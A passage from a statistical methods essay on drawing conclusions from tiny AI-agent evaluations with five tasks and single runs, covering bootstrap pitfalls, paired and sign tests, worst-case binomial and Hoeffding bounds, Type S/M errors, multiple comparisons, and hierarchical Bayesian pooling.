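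The two papers disagree only about the range in between, up to the "few hundred" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues, who deliberately avoid naming a single cutoff because it depends on the success rate. Anglin's simulations support this. With fewer than 50 results, coverage was often around 92.5% for true rates between 0.5 and 0.7, but at higher rates it was often below 90% and sometimes fell to 60% or lower. The papers don't disagree about five tasks, because nothing in Miller's argument supports using the normal approximation for so few.

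### Why the bootstrap doesn't help

The bootstrap is a popular alternative because it needs no formula. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, so some results may appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, averages each sample, and uses the middle 95% of those averages as the interval. This method treats the observed results as a stand-in for the population, which is reasonable for a thousand results but not for five.

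Resampling B's five tasks gives a bootstrap interval from 0.4 to 1. This is close to the Wilson interval but includes a rate of 1, which is impossible for an agent that has already failed a task. If B had passed all five tasks, every resample would contain five passes and the interval would have no width. The bootstrap interval therefore misses the true rate in the same data sets as the normal approximation. Under Bowyer and colleagues' design, it would cover the true rate about 65% of the time with five tasks.

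The bootstrap also gives too narrow an interval for the mean number of tool calls. Condition A's counts were 12, 30, 18, 25 and 40. Across the 3,125 ways to draw five of these with replacement, the middle 95% of means runs from 16.8 to 33.6. The interval based on the t-distribution, which suits roughly normal data, runs from 11.6 to 38.4. The bootstrap interval is less than two-thirds as wide, for two reasons. Resampling n results reproduces, on average, only (n − 1)/n of the variance of the mean, or 80% for five. It also doesn't allow for the imprecision of a standard deviation estimated from five numbers, which the t-based interval does by using a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96.

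An analyst might instead keep the five tasks fixed and resample the runs within each task to try to measure run-to-run variance. With one run per cell, every resample is identical to the original data, so B's interval is 0.8 to 0.8. The same formula gives this result, since (n − 1)/n is zero when n is 1. Software will report this interval without an error message, and a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the agent is perfectly consistent.

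Even when a study repeats its runs, resampling only the runs doesn't support a claim about new tasks. D'Oro and colleagues simulated a benchmark of 15 apps, with eight task types per app, 27 configurations per type and three runs per configuration. Resampling only the runs gave intervals that covered the true score 17% of the time. Coverage rose to 56% when configurations were also resampled, and to 95% when task types were too. That last figure depends on having 120 task types to resample.

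When there are few groups, even a bootstrap that resamples whole groups gives intervals that miss the true value too often. Anglin simulated people who each wrote about 30 texts, and resampled the people. Coverage was below 90% with fewer than 20 people, despite the hundreds of texts. Anglin's remedy, which resembles Wilson's formula, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling. For independent results this brought coverage to about 95% or higher, but the smallest sample in that test had ten results. For five passes out of five, the remedy gives an interval from 0.57 to 1. Wilson's formula gives the same interval to two decimal places without resampling.

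## What five pairs of results say about a difference between conditions

The intervals for A's and B's success rates overlap for most of their length. Comparing these separate intervals is a poor way to judge the difference between conditions, because the agent attempted the same five tasks under both.

Comparing the conditions task by task greatly reduces the standard error of the difference in tool calls. If the same counts had come from five tasks under A and five other tasks under B, the standard error would be √((117 + 157.5)/5), or 7.4 calls, and a rise of 9 calls could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The mean of the five paired differences (8, 11, 4, 13 and 9) has a standard error of only 1.5 calls. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it takes no extra runs, and recommends paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions.

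### The paired t-test

The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error, which gives 9/1.52 = 5.93. If the true mean difference were zero and the differences were normally distributed, the probability of a ratio at least this far from zero, in either direction, would be 0.004. The 95% interval is 9 ± 2.78 × 1.52, or 4.8 to 13.2 calls. The standard error includes both run noise and differences between tasks in the effect of B, so the interval is appropriate for claims about similar tasks.

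The multiplier of 2.78 allows for the imprecision of the estimated standard deviation, 3.39. With five values from a normal distribution, the 95% range for the true standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, here 2.0 to 9.7 calls. When the five values happen to be close together, the standard error is too small. An interval of ± 1.96 standard errors would run from 6.0 to 12.0 calls, but intervals like this contain the true mean in only 88% of studies.

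William Gosset worked out the correction in *The Probable Error of a Mean*, which he published in 1908 under the name Student. To check the mathematics, he wrote the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals on pieces of cardboard, shuffled them, and drew 750 samples of four.

The t-test works with five values if its assumptions hold. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, simulated 100,000 samples per scenario. With five normally distributed values and no true effect, the test gave a false positive 5% of the time. When the true mean was one standard deviation from zero, the test detected the effect in 40% of samples, and at two standard deviations it did so in 91%. The observed mean of the tool-call differences is 2.7 standard deviations from zero, and five tasks can detect an effect this large and consistent.

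### The sign test and the permutation test

The sign test uses only the direction of each difference. If B has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs are equally likely. All five signs agree in two of those patterns, so a result in which they agree has a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625.

The permutation test also uses the sizes of the differences. It keeps the numbers 8, 11, 4, 13 and 9, gives them plus and minus signs in all 32 possible ways, and calculates the mean each time. Only the all-plus and all-minus patterns give a mean as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is again 2/32, or 0.0625. The *evalci* software library for comparing language models (Chandrahas, 2026) provides this test and lists every pattern when there are 12 items or fewer.

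With five tasks, neither test can give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625. If B had added 9,000 calls to every task, the p-value would be the same. A sixth task that agreed with the others would lower it to 0.031. A one-sided test on the existing five would also give 0.031, but it is valid only if the experimenter predicted, before seeing the results, that B would add calls. That prediction would have been reasonable.

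### Why the p-values differ by a factor of 16

The t-test gives a p-value of 0.004 and the permutation test gives 0.0625 for the same five differences. The t-test's value is smaller because the test assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and five draws from a normal distribution centred on zero would rarely all land on the same side, far from zero and close together.

Other distributions can produce that result much more often. Suppose B has no effect, but the second run of each task takes about 9 calls fewer because the agent finds files left over from the first. The experimenter tosses a coin for each task to decide which condition goes first. Every difference will be close to +9 or −9. All five will have the same sign in one study out of 16, and in those studies the t-test will usually give a p-value below 0.01. P-values that low would therefore turn up in about 5%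 of all such studies instead of 1%. The sign test would give 0.0625 when all five signs agree, which is exactly the probability of that happening here.

The t-test can be more misleading when the distribution of differences is lopsided. Suppose B adds about 9 calls on nine tasks out of ten, but saves 81 on the tenth because an early test exposes the bug. The average effect is zero, but 59% of random samples of five tasks include none of the tasks where B saves calls. In those studies, the t-test would show a clear increase.

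The five recorded differences give no sign of this, because a sample without an exceptional task looks regular. Student made the same point, that a small sample gives "no real information" about how a population departs from normality, and concluded that one might as well assume the normal curve, which is usually a close approximation. The psychologist Sidney Siegel drew the opposite conclusion in the 1950s, arguing, as de Winter recounts, that researchers with samples as small as six should avoid the t-test unless they know the population's distribution exactly. A researcher who followed this advice with five pairs and used a two-sided sign or permutation test could never get a p-value below 0.05.

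Simulations support Student's view for many kinds of data, but not for strongly skewed data. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026) reports that the t-test keeps its 5% error rate when data take only a few distinct values or have heavy tails, at sample sizes typical of research on search engines. With extreme skew, the test needed about 500 observations to return to that rate. In de Winter's simulations with a strongly skewed distribution, the test gave false positives 15% of the time with three values and 14% with fifteen. *How Many Random Seeds* (2018) includes a real comparison of reinforcement-learning algorithms, with five runs each, that gave a false positive. The scores seemed to form two clusters.

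Tool-call counts are probably skewed, since a run that gets stuck can go on for a long time. But if B has no effect on a task, both runs of that task come from the same distribution, so their difference is symmetric however skewed the counts are. Skew is therefore mainly a problem for claims about the average effect across tasks, as in the example where B occasionally saves 81 calls.

The interval depends less on normality than the p-value does. If the five tasks are a random sample, the population median difference lies between the smallest and largest observed differences unless all five fall on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2/32. The range from 4 to 13 calls is therefore a 93.75% confidence interval for the median, whatever the shape of the distribution, and it is almost the same as the t interval of 4.8 to 13.2. The data support an increase of several calls on a typical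 task fairly well, but the p-value of 0.004 is reliable only if the differences are close to normally distributed.

### The pass/fail results

The differences in passes are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.4 and its standard error is √(0.3/5), or 0.245, so the 95% t interval is 0.4 ± 0.68, or −0.28 to 1.08. The upper limit is impossible, because a difference between two success rates cannot exceed 1. A normal distribution also poorly describes differences that can only be −1, 0 or 1.

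The sign test leaves out the three tasks that had the same result under both conditions. The other two both favour B. If the conditions did not differ, two tasks would favour the same condition half the time, so p = 0.5. McNemar's exact test, a standard method for paired pass/fail data that Chandrahas's library also includes, does the same calculation.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for such comparisons because every other method they tried fell well short of its stated coverage in small paired samples. Their simpler version treats the two conditions separately and gives each success rate a uniform prior. For the invented data, it produces an interval of about −0.2 to 0.7 for the difference and an 88% probability that B's success rate is higher than A's.

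That 88% depends heavily on the prior. Two success rates drawn independently from a uniform distribution differ by a third on average, so the calculation assumes that one added line of instructions typically changes the pass rate by 33 points. An experimenter who expects a change of a few points should be much less convinced by a lead of two tasks.

### A test that needs no variance estimate

For passes and failures, the experimenter can test whether B made any difference on these five tasks without estimating the run-to-run variance. The test replaces the unknown variance with the largest value it could have. It works as follows:

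1. Suppose that B has no effect. Task 1 then has the same success probability, p₁, under both conditions, task 2 has p₂ under both, and so on.
2. Add B's passes to A's failures. The total equals B's passes minus A's passes, plus 5. In the invented data it is 4 + 3 = 7.
3. If the runs are independent, this total counts the successes in ten independent trials. On task 1, the run under B adds one with probability p₁, and the run under A adds one with probability 1 − p₁. These two probabilities average one half, and the same holds for every other task.
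4. Hoeffding, in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, showed in 1956 that, for a given average probability, the number of successes varies most when all the probabilities are equal. The worst case is therefore a probability of one half in every trial, which makes the total Binomial(10, ½), like the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin.

*Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009) considers the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials whose success probabilities may differ, and describes the binomial as the least concentrated of these distributions with the same mean. Hoeffding's result applies to the probability of an extreme total as well as to the variance, so the coin-toss probabilities are upper limits on the p-value.

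| Gap between A and B | Same chance as, in ten tosses | Two-sided p-value, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks | 0 or 10 heads | 0.002 |
| 4 tasks | at most 1 or at least 9 heads | 0.021 |
| 3 tasks | at most 2 or at least 8 heads | 0.11 |
| 2 tasks (observed) | at most 3 or at least 7 heads | 0.34 |

Chance alone could therefore easily produce the observed gap of two tasks. The probability of a gap of two or more might be lower than 0.34. It would be only 10% if the agent passed every task with probability 0.9 under both conditions. But the experimenter can't use the smaller figure, because one run per cell isn't enough to determine the success probabilities.

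The test is also valid if B helps on some of the five tasks and hurts equally on others, because the ten probabilities still average one half. A significant result is therefore evidence about the average difference over these five tasks, which is the estimand for a claim about fixed tasks. Testing other values of that average in the same way gives a 95% interval of −0.30 to 0.87. This is the Clopper-Pearson interval for seven successes in ten, rescaled from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1. Even if B had passed all five tasks and A none, the lower limit would be 0.38.

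#### How it gets below 0.0625

If all five tasks fail under A and pass under B, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625 from the sign test and 0.002 from the worst-case binomial test. The sign test takes as given that the two runs of each task had different results and considers only which condition won. If the conditions are equally good, each task then has a 1/2 chance of favouring B, and the chance that all five do is 1/32.

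The binomial test also uses the fact that the two runs disagreed. If B has no effect, the chance that a task fails under A and passes under B is (1 − p)p, which is never more than 1/4. The chance that all five tasks do this is therefore at most (1/4)⁵, or 1/1,024. Doubling 1/32 and 1/1,024 to allow for a difference in either direction gives the two p-values.

The binomial test needs all ten runs to be independent. Suppose a server fault makes every run fail on Monday, and every run passes on Tuesday. For each task, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether A or B runs on Monday, and the other runs on Tuesday. One condition then passes and the other fails on every task, and the chance that the same condition passes all five is 2/32. The sign test gives this probability correctly because the coin tosses make A and B equally likely to pass each task. The binomial test understates it by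 a factor of 32.

#### What it can't show about other tasks

The binomial test is only valid for these five tasks. If the extra instruction reliably turned failure into success on half the tasks in a population and success into failure on the other half, its average effect would be zero. But a random sample of five tasks would contain only one kind with probability 2/32, so a gap of five tasks would occur in 6.25% of studies, not 0.2%. In those studies, the test result would correctly indicate that the instruction matters on the five sampled tasks but would be misleading about the population.

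The method doesn't carry over to tool calls either, because counts have no upper limit and therefore no worst case.

### How often the better condition wins

The worse condition can also pass more tasks in a study. Suppose the true success rate on every task is 0.6 under the better condition and 0.4 under the other. The number of passes under the better condition plus the number of failures under the other then follows a Binomial(10, 0.6) distribution. The better condition passes more tasks in 63% of studies, the same number in 20% and fewer in 17%. The table gives the same calculation for larger differences. Its last column covers only studies with a gap of at least four tasks, the smallest gap that gives a p-value below 0.05 in the worst-case test.

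| True success rates | Better condition leads | Tie | Better condition trails | Gap of four or more | Average overstatement in those studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 63% | 20% | 17% | 4.8% | 4.1 times |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 15% | 2.1 times |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.6% | 38% | 1.4 times |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 74% | 1.1 times |

Gelman and Carlin (2014) name these risks in *Beyond Power Calculations*. Power is the probability that a study of this design gives a significant result when there is a true effect. The Type S error rate is the share of significant results with the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

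With true rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the power is only 4.8%, compared with a 2.1% chance of a significant result when both rates are 0.5. About 3.5% of the significant results favour the worse condition. All of the significant results overstate the size of the difference at least fourfold, because the smallest significant gap is 0.8 and the true one is 0.2. Gelman and Carlin call it a misconception that a significant result from such a weak study is an impressive achievement. For unbiased, normally distributed estimates, they find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs when it is below 10%.

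Gelman and Carlin discuss a psychology paper that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle (p = 0.035). They considered 2 points a generous guess for the true difference because polls had varied so little during that election campaign. If the true difference were 2 points, the study would have had 6% power, 24% of significant results would have the wrong sign, and significant results would exaggerate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average.

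People who run five-task studies often skip significance testing and just report which condition did better. With true rates of 0.6 and 0.4, skipping the test makes wrong signs more common and exaggeration smaller. Among studies without a tie, 21% favour the worse condition, and the average observed gap is 1.8 times the true one.

The table assumes the same success rates on every task, which makes the results as noisy as possible for those averages. An agent could also have a true difference of 0.2 because B always passes one task that A always fails, and the results on the other four never vary. B would then lead by exactly one task in every study, so the observed gap would always equal the true difference but never be significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which applied these calculations to comparisons of language models, also found that both errors grow as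 test sets and true differences shrink, and as the two models agree on fewer items.

#### Where the assumed effect comes from

A calculation like this needs a guess at the true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the study. If the experimenter assumes that the true rates equal the observed 0.8 and 0.4, the exaggeration to be checked is already part of the assumption. (Even then, the power would be only 14%.)

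Suppose B moved a score by about a tenth of the run-to-run standard deviation, as the instruction to verify answers did in Wiedmann and colleagues' science tasks. With normally distributed noise, a five-task study would have about 5% power to detect this effect, even if the experimenter knew the standard deviation. About a third of the significant results would have the wrong sign, and on average they would overstate the size of the effect by a factor of about 15.

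De Winter adds that the value of a significant result also depends on what share of the tested ideas work. Suppose half the instructions that experimenters try leave the success rate at 0.5, and the other half raise it from 0.4 to 0.6. About three in ten of the results that pass the worst-case test would then be false positives, even though the test's false-positive rate is 2.1%.

#### The objection to Type S and Type M errors

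Statisticians disagree about whether these error rates are the best way to describe the problem. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they don't help researchers design studies or interpret results. It recommends using the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that would be significant, and testing against the smallest effect that matters instead of against zero. In a blog post about this critique, *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, Lakens (2025) questions whether Gelman still recommends the calculations, since Gelman had described their value as mainly rhetorical and rarely uses them.

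Gelman replies below the post that the calculations are meant for results selected because they were significant. Gelman seldom selects results this way but still recommends the calculations to researchers who do, and advises simulating a study before collecting any data.

For five pass/fail tasks, the critical effect size is the simpler tool. It is 0.8, and the experimenter can calculate it before the first run without guessing the true effect. An experimenter who expects a smaller improvement therefore knows that any significant result would exaggerate it. The binomial test can also be used to test for a minimum effect. If an average rise of 0.1 or less would not be worth having, a gap of four tasks in B's favour rejects a rise that small with a one-sided p-value of at most 0.023. But neither method shows how often the worse condition would lead, which matters to an experimenter who will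 adopt whichever condition leads. When the true rates are 0.6 and 0.4, the worse condition would lead in one study in six.

### Many outcome measures

Agents leave detailed records, so an experimenter can compare A and B on many measures besides passes, such as tokens, minutes, cost, files opened and error messages. If B has no effect and there are no ties, each measure has a 1/16 chance of moving in the same direction on all five tasks. With ten independent measures, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or 48%.

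Real measures are correlated. An agent that makes more calls usually also uses more tokens and takes longer, so ten measures may give only three or four separate chances of a false alarm. A false alarm is therefore less likely than it would be with ten independent measures. But when one measure moves in the same direction on every task, several others may move with it and look like independent confirmation.

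Chandrahas's library corrects for every comparison the analyst made, including those left out of the write-up. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons. A published table gives nine models' scores on a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

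With five tasks, few results remain significant after correcting for ten measures. The sign test's smallest possible p-value rises from 0.0625 to 0.625. A t-test p-value of 0.004 becomes 0.04, which is still below 0.05 but depends entirely on the normality assumption. In the binomial test, a gap of five tasks would remain significant at 0.02, but the p-value for a gap of four would rise to 0.21.

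*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) argues that researchers should worry about wrong signs and wrong magnitudes rather than false positives, because true effects are rarely exactly zero. That fits agent studies, where an extra line of instructions probably changes almost every measure a little. Searching ten measures for the biggest change is still risky, because, as the paper also notes, large estimates are a by-product of large standard errors. The measure with the biggest change is therefore likely to be noisy, and its change is likely to be an overestimate.

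Experimenters can avoid most of this by naming one main outcome before the first run. In the invented study, that would presumably have been the pass rate, whose p-value is 0.34 at most. The tool calls have the smaller p-value, and correcting for two measures only doubles it from 0.004 to 0.008. If the experimenter had looked at eight more measures but reported only these two, readers could not know that the corrected p-value should be 0.04, to account for all ten.

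## Assumptions that can stand in for repeated trials

Any interval for the five tasks in the invented study depends on the run-to-run variance, which can't be estimated from one run per cell. Without more runs, an experimenter has to assume a value for that variance or an upper limit on it. The worst-case binomial test assumes the largest variance that pass/fail scores could have. Other assumptions extend this approach to other kinds of score or replace the worst case with a more realistic variance.

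### Knowing only the range of the scores

Many scorers give partial credit, such as the share of a task's software tests that the agent's code passes. The binomial test doesn't cover such scores, but an inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963 does. It has two premises: each score lies between known limits, and the runs are independent. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form. If S is a sum of independent quantities, and the i-th lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, then

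P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²)

Each of five scores between 0 and 1 contributes between 0 and 1/5 to their mean, so the squared ranges sum to 0.2. Setting the right-hand side of the two-sided Hoeffding inequality to 0.05 gives t = 0.61, so the 95% interval is the mean ± 0.61. A difference between two such means has ten contributions, whose squared ranges sum to 0.4, so its 95% interval is the difference ± 0.86.

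The proof shows what the inequality assumes about noise:

1. For any positive number λ, the chance that S exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most the average of exp(λ(S − E[S])) divided by exp(λt).
2. Because the runs are independent, that average is a product with one factor per run.
3. Each factor is at most exp(λ²(bᵢ − aᵢ)²/8), however the score is distributed between its limits. A normal variable gives exactly this factor if its standard deviation is half the range.
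4. The value of λ that makes the bound smallest gives exp(−2t²/Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²). Allowing for deviations in the other direction doubles it.

Hoeffding's inequality treats every run as if it were as noisy as a fair coin toss between the lowest and highest possible scores, which has a standard deviation of half the range. Suppose the partial scores averaged 0.4 under A and 0.8 under B. The interval for the difference would run from −0.46 to 1, the largest possible difference. If runs are scored only as pass or fail, the binomial test gives a narrower interval, −0.30 to 0.87, so there is no reason to use Hoeffding's.

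*A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) notes that the general form doesn't require identically distributed variables, so it can be used for five fixed tasks of unequal difficulty. If the claim is about a wider population of tasks and the five are a random sample from it, the ± 0.61 for one condition still holds. The ± 0.86 for the difference between two conditions doesn't, because the two runs of a task share that task's difficulty and so aren't independent. The analyst has to use the five per-task differences instead. Each lies between −1 and 1, which gives an interval of ± 1.21. That interval would include zero even if the mean difference were 1, the largest possible value.

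The main objection is that these intervals are too wide to be much use. If partial scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval for the fixed tasks would be ± 0.12 instead of ± 0.86. The problem is worse for tool calls, where the observed rise of 9 would have an interval of ± 86 even if the harness capped every run at 100 calls.

*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) describes tighter bounds for random samples. Anderson's 1969 bound, for example, uses a band around the distribution of the observed scores. Suppose all five runs under B scored 0.8. In a simple version of the method, the band implies that at least 39% of tasks like these would score 0.8 or less, and at least 39% would score 0.8 or more. The mean is highest if the rest score 1 and lowest if the rest score 0, which gives an interval of 0.31 to 0.92.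 Hoeffding's interval would be 0.19 to 1. Phan and colleagues prove that one of their bounds is never looser than Anderson's, and that it becomes the Clopper-Pearson limit when scores can only be 0 or 1.

Another bound, by Maurer and Pontil, uses the observed variance instead of the worst case. With five scores, its one-sided 95% limit adds 2.15 to the mean, plus a term that depends on the observed variance, although no score can exceed 1. Five results are therefore too few for a guaranteed bound to benefit from estimating the variance.

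### Borrowing a variance from another study

An experimenter can also take the run-to-run variance from a study that repeated its runs. This assumes that the agent, tasks and outcome in that study are about as unpredictable as those in the new one. The published coding results, for example, imply a standard deviation of 7 to 18 percentage points for a pass rate over five tasks, with a median of 15.

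To apply these figures to the observed gap of two tasks, suppose that B has no effect. A task with success probability p then has a p(1 − p) chance of passing only under B and the same chance of passing only under A. This probability equals the task's run-to-run variance. If it is the same for all five tasks, it determines the chance that either condition leads by two or more.

| Borrowed standard deviation of a pass rate over five tasks | Two-sided p-value for the observed gap |
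|---|---|
| 7 points (lowest in the coding results) | 0.01 |
| 15 points (median) | 0.14 |
| 18 points (highest) | 0.23 |
| 22 points (largest possible) | 0.34 |

The p-value crosses 0.05 at about 11 points, which is well inside the published range, so an experimenter who wants a significant result can get one by choosing which published study to rely on. Hand-picked tasks tend to be noisier than the average of a large benchmark, so the lower rows are more realistic here.

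A pilot on the experimenter's own tasks avoids some of this uncertainty but still requires an assumption about the cells it leaves out. Suppose the experimenter reruns task 1 under condition A many times and finds a standard deviation of 3 tool calls. If every run in the study has that standard deviation, the interval for the average rise over the five fixed tasks is 5.3 to 12.7 calls. But 3 is also a quarter of the 12 calls that task 1 originally took, and if every run's standard deviation is a quarter of its number of calls, the interval is −0.8 to 18.8. The pilot is equally consistent with both assumptions, and rerunning one of the longer tasks would help to choose between them.

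Geneticists have more experience with borrowed variances, because many of their experiments had only one sample per condition. The program edgeR, which looks for genes that are more active in one condition than another, used to fill in a low value for the missing variance estimate. Robinson (2012) explained in *edgeR dispersions* that it now stops with an error instead, because users should make a conscious decision about having no replicates.

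A PhD student posting as Guest User in *edgeR dispersion value* quoted the manual's typical values for the standard deviation as a share of the mean: 0.4 for human data, 0.1 for genetically identical organisms, and 0.01 for repeated measurements of the same sample. The student's species didn't clearly fit any of these categories. Robinson (2013) replied in the same thread, advising the student to use judgement and treat the p-values with suspicion, because they depend so heavily on the chosen value.

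In *edgeR bcvvalue related significant number of genes*, another user, Manoharan, had more than 10,000 significant genes and didn't know which BCV value to choose. Gordon Smyth recommended a value from similar samples with replicates, but added that no value was "right". Without replicates, he wrote, the aim is to rank genes more than to measure significance rigorously. Similarly, in an agent study with many outcomes, a borrowed variance can help decide which differences deserve more runs, even when it can't establish that any of them are real.

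### How noisy the runs would have to be

In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst finds the variance at which the conclusion would change and asks whether the real variance could be that large, rather than choosing a variance and calculating an interval from it.

For the tool calls on the five fixed tasks, the 95% interval is

9 ± 1.96 × σ × √(2/5)

where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation. The lower end reaches zero when σ is about 7.3 calls. The formula assumes independent runs and an approximately normal mean difference, but it doesn't require equal noise in every cell. If the noise differs, σ² is the average of the ten variances. If each run's standard deviation is instead a fixed percentage of its length, the tipping point is about 23%.

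Real noise could be higher. The published token counts suggest a run-to-run standard deviation of roughly 30%, although tokens probably vary more than calls do. On that evidence alone, a rise of 9 calls would be unconvincing.

But the invented data are evidence against that much noise. If the noise is equal in every cell, the five differences are even enough to limit σ to about 6.9 calls. If the noise is proportional to length, differences this even would occur in only two or three studies out of a hundred at the tipping point, and in about one in a hundred if the noise were 30% of length. Unless the noise is confined to a few cells, it is more likely to be below 7.3 calls than above.

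It is hard to believe that all the noise is in task 5, because the agent would then never vary on the other four coding tasks. If each of task 5's two runs had a standard deviation of about 16 calls and the other eight runs were perfectly repeatable, task 5's difference would fall within 5 calls of the expected one in about one in six studies, so the evenness would be only a mild coincidence.

Noise shared by all runs in a condition is a more serious problem, because the formula treats the runs as independent. If a faulty tool had added about 9 calls to every B run, the differences would look as even as they do now. No assumption about σ would protect against this, but alternating the order of A and B would.

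If the noise is normal and equally large in every cell, the paired t interval of 4.8 to 13.2 is already valid for the fixed tasks, and the tipping point adds little. The tipping point is useful to a reader who doubts those conditions, because it replaces them with a single number to assess. It has no probability attached, so readers with different experience of agents can still disagree about it.

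### Partial pooling

Statistical models can also combine information across tasks. In a mixed model, some terms, such as the average effect of B, are common to the whole study, and others are drawn at random for each task. A hierarchical Bayesian model has the same structure but adds a prior for each unknown quantity, including the variances.

Both kinds of model use partial pooling. In task 3, B added only 4 calls, against an average of 9. An analyst could accept the 4 as the effect on that task, or ignore it and use the 9. Partial pooling gives a compromise:

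estimate = w × 4 + (1 − w) × 9

Here w is the variance of the true effects between tasks, divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance of a difference. The estimate is 9 if the differences are all noise (w = 0), 4 if there is no noise (w = 1), and 6.5 if the two variances are equal (w = 0.5). The compromise is more accurate on average than either extreme, provided that w is about right.

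The five differences have a total variance of 11.5, but one run per cell isn't enough to divide it between noise and interaction, meaning real variation in B's effect across tasks. The R package lme4 returns an error by default if the model includes a separate effect of B on each task, because it would have to estimate ten random effects as well as the noise from only ten results. Leaving out those separate effects removes the error, but an analyst can then easily report the residual variance of 5.75 as noise alone, when it also includes any interaction. NIST points out that mixed models allow some checks of their assumptions, but no check on these ten results could separate noise from interaction.

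Empirical Bayes methods use the data to estimate how much to pool. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) used one to estimate language models' accuracy on individual topics, combining each topic's own average with a prediction from the other topics. This reduced mean squared error by about 30% compared with using the topic averages alone. But each dataset had between 40 and more than 200 topics, and the method needs a noise variance for each one. The usual estimate, p̂(1 − p̂)/n, is zero for a single pass or failure, so the formula would do no pooling. Fogliato and colleagues also warn that their intervals reach the stated coverage on average across topics, but not necessarily for any particular one.

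#### What HiBayES claims for small data sets

In *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present hierarchical Bayesian models for AI evaluations, with software. They claim robust estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which seems to suit a study with ten runs.

Their examples are much larger. One estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from single answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Another compares two models on four benchmarks with 257 to 3,498 questions each. The example they describe as low in data uses GAIA, with 165 tasks and ten repeats per task and model, giving 11,650 results. Ten results are few for one task, but the statistical model can use the other 164 tasks to estimate how much success rates differ between tasks, and the repeats to estimate how much results vary between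 runs. A study with five tasks and one run per cell has very little data for the first estimate and none for the second.

In the GAIA model, a parameter φ controls how far the success rates spread beyond what the other terms explain. With only one run per cell, φ would have no effect on the probability of a pass, for the same reason that the spread d had none in the proof about single trials, so the data couldn't change what the analyst believed about φ beforehand. Luettgau and colleagues' prior puts φ between 0.25 and 37 with 95% probability, and that range would stay the same however many cells were run once each. Lasting differences between cells could then account for anywhere from 3% to 80% of the remaining variance. The software would print this range in the same table as quantities that the data did inform.

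The model did well on the data it was built for. On most GAIA tasks, the agents passed either every attempt or none, and the version with φ fitted this pattern better than one without it. But that comparison was possible only because each task had repeated trials.

Repeats don't guarantee accurate intervals either. In *Knowing When to Stop*, a follow-up from the same institute, Pilditch (2026) simulated evaluations with 20 to 100 items and ten runs per item. The hierarchical model's 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to the finite samples and to estimating the population average indirectly.

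Most of the shortfall arises because the software averages success rates over the items in the sample, while the simulation compares the result with the population average, taken over all possible items. In this design, differences between items and noise between runs contribute equally to the variance of the score. A 94% interval that allows only for run noise would therefore contain the population average about 82% of the time, close to the rate in the simulation.

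#### Priors when there are few groups

A few groups provide little information about how much groups differ, even when the noise is known. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows this with data on test coaching in eight schools. A uniform prior on the standard deviation between schools gave plausible results, mostly below 20 points on a test scored from 200 to 800. An inverse-gamma prior, which many analysts considered uninformative, gave results that largely reproduced the prior.

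Gelman then refitted the model with only three of the schools. The uniform prior now allowed standard deviations too large to be reasonable, so the model pooled the schools too little. A half-Cauchy prior, which favours smaller values but allows large ones, removed most of the problem. Gelman worries that the uniform prior may cause the same overestimation with four or five groups, as in a five-task study.

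The paper assumes that the noise within each group can be estimated from the data, so it solves an easier problem than the one an experimenter faces with one run per cell. Default priors also change. By 2018, the preferred choice in *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, a post on Gelman's blog, was a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. Whether that scale is suitable depends on the units. For effects measured in tool calls, it would make a standard deviation above 2 calls improbable before anyone had run the agent.

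### Testing a result by changing the prior

The simplest test is to refit the model with different priors and see which conclusions change. For the tool calls, suppose the analyst uses half-normal priors for two standard deviations, with a scale of 5 calls for the noise in a difference and 2 calls for the true differences between tasks. Before seeing any data, the analyst expects 29% of the variance to come from true differences. After the five results, the expected share is 30%, and the estimated effect on task 3 is 7.5 calls.

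If the analyst swaps the two priors, the expected share is 71% before the data and 70% after, and the estimate for task 3 falls to 5.5 calls. The standard error for the five fixed tasks also falls, from roughly 1.3 calls to 0.8. Both versions fit the data equally well and give the same interval for the population of similar tasks, because the fit and the interval depend only on the total variance. An analyst can therefore report the population interval without justifying how the variance is split, but needs a reason to prefer one prior when estimating task 3.

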